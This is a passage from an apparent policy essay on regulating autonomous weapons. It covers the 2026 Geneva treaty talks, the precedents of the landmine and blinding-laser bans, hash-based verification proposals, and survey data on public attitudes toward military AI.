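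Company limits still have some effect. Amodei's refusal made a contract clause a matter of public debate, and several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI in the months that followed. A contract for "any lawful use" also depends on what the law allows, so if Congress passed the Senate committee's rules, OpenAI's contract would no longer cover uses that broke them. Legislation could restrict military use where one company's refusal could not, because it would apply to every supplier.

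### The Geneva conference

Treaties are meant to restrain rival states, which domestic laws cannot do. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. The convention's review conference met in Geneva for five days in November 2026.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict these weapons. The Afghan news agency Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and any one of them could have blocked it because the convention works by consensus. Consensus among the 128 states is hard to reach even without committed opponents. If each state independently had a 99% chance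 of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28%.

The conference settled for a two-year mandate under which a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to the Turkish outlet Anews, and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

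The mandate is a real change from discussing possible elements of an agreement to drafting one. But the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can oppose it again in 2028, and by then they will probably have more autonomous weapons to protect from restrictions.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one in another forum, by majority vote and without the main military powers, as opponents of landmines did. In October, 163 states, about 84% of the UN's members, voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution that called for the negotiation of an instrument. The vote is not binding and does not require any government to give up weapons, but it shows that enough states would be willing to take this route.

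### Mines and blinding lasers

In 1996, the parties to the same convention tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and in December 1997 they signed a treaty banning the mines. About 165 states eventually joined, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

The treaty is a close precedent because it bans mines that the victim sets off but permits similar devices that a soldier detonates by command. In effect, its members gave up the version of the weapon that kills without anyone's decision. Russia, China and the United States did not join, so the members accepted a disadvantage against rivals who kept their mines. The strongest version of the fourth premise implies that they would not have done so.

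The threat to countries near Russia grew after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which its forces laid mines on a huge scale. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russian territory, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland had joined only in 2012. Under the treaty, a member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

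The five withdrawals are only about 3% of the members, but that figure is misleading because most members have no enemy likely to invade them and so were never under much pressure to leave. Of the EU and NATO members that border Russia, all but Norway left. Norway's decision to stay shows that fear of a strong neighbour does not always lead a state to withdraw.

The ban on blinding lasers has lasted better. In 1995 the parties to the convention prohibited laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely, and they have not been widely used in any war since. The same forum, working under the same consensus rule, has failed to ban autonomous weapons. The laser ban was easy to accept because it was narrow. Armies kept the lasers they valued, such as those that measure distance, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle, and soldiers had many other ways to stop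 an enemy.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state gives up | A cheap way to slow an invasion | Very little | Reaction time, resistance to jamming, perhaps numbers |
| Where the line lies | The victim sets it off | Its purpose is to blind | Disputed |
| Evidence of a breach | Mines in the ground, injured civilians | A pattern of eye injuries | Often none |
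| Result so far | Wide ban, with withdrawals under threat | Ban largely intact | Two more years of talks |

The comparison suggests that states keep a ban when they lose little by abstaining. A treaty against only those autonomous weapons that target people would be more like the laser ban than a treaty against all autonomous weapons. Navies could keep their anti-missile guns, so they would have less reason to refuse the treaty. Armies fighting infantry under heavy jamming would still have a strong motive to leave it.

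### Checking what software does

States might also stay in a treaty if they could be sure that their rivals were obeying it, but that is hard to check. The air-defence battery described earlier looks the same in all three of its modes. A drone flown by a pilot over a radio link may carry software that can also choose targets alone. Even if inspectors examined the code, a technician could install a different version soon after they left.

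An attack leaves little evidence either. Investigators cannot tell from a truck's wreckage whether a pilot or a program selected the truck as a target. This is the main difference from mines and lasers, where victims' injuries show how the weapon worked.

Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy in 2013, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. It would work roughly like this:

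1. During each attack, the control station records the sensor images, the operator's commands and the times.
2. The state runs the record through a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short code. If anyone later alters the file, the code no longer matches.
3. The state gives inspectors the code alone, which reveals no military secrets.
4. If another state disputes the attack, the inspectors ask for the record and check it against the code.

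Inspectors could detect violations without examining every attack. If a state carried out 1,000 attacks and let software choose the target in 50 of them, inspectors who examined 60 records at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

The code proves only that nobody has changed the record since the state made it. A dishonest state could have a program send the operator's approval, and the record would look normal. Even an accurate record might show a person approving a target every 20 seconds, which would satisfy the inspectors without giving anyone real control.

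Records also come too late to prevent a sudden change of policy. In the earlier example of two calm rivals, cheating was worthwhile only if it stayed hidden for at least seven years. A state could keep an automatic mode hidden and untested for decades, then switch it on when a war began. Its rivals, knowing this, would want one too. The need for testing offers some protection, since software untested in realistic conditions may fail, and large trials are harder to hide than code.

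A treaty can last without strong verification. The mine ban treaty relies mainly on states' own reports, and most members have kept to it. But a state in danger will want stronger assurance that others are complying, and autonomy is among the hardest military capabilities to verify.

### What the public accepts

Campaigners hope that public opposition will make up for weak treaties. Such opposition has some standing in law. Under the Martens clause, a principle dating from 1899, people remain protected by "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a case.

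The best recent evidence on public opinion comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, a survey of 9,000 adults in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Average ratings for four of the countries show the pattern:

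| | Britain | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.14 |

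The average rating for the fully autonomous system fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain. People in all four countries agreed strongly with the principle in the last row but were lukewarm, rather than hostile, towards a machine that violates it. The wording may explain part of the gap, because the question described a defensive system and did not mention civilians. Many people also had no firm view of the system. Between 23% and 33% of respondents in these countries did not rate it, while no more than 10% declined to answer on the principle.

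Public opposition to decision-support systems such as Maven is therefore weak. Opposition to weapons that kill by themselves is stronger, but it might be only mild if a government called such a weapon defensive.

In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw greater dangers in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that some respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because they expect its enemies to have it. The survey did not ask what respondents expected of other countries, so it cannot confirm this explanation. If the explanation is right, campaigners who warn how powerful autonomous weapons will be may persuade some people that their country needs these weapons.
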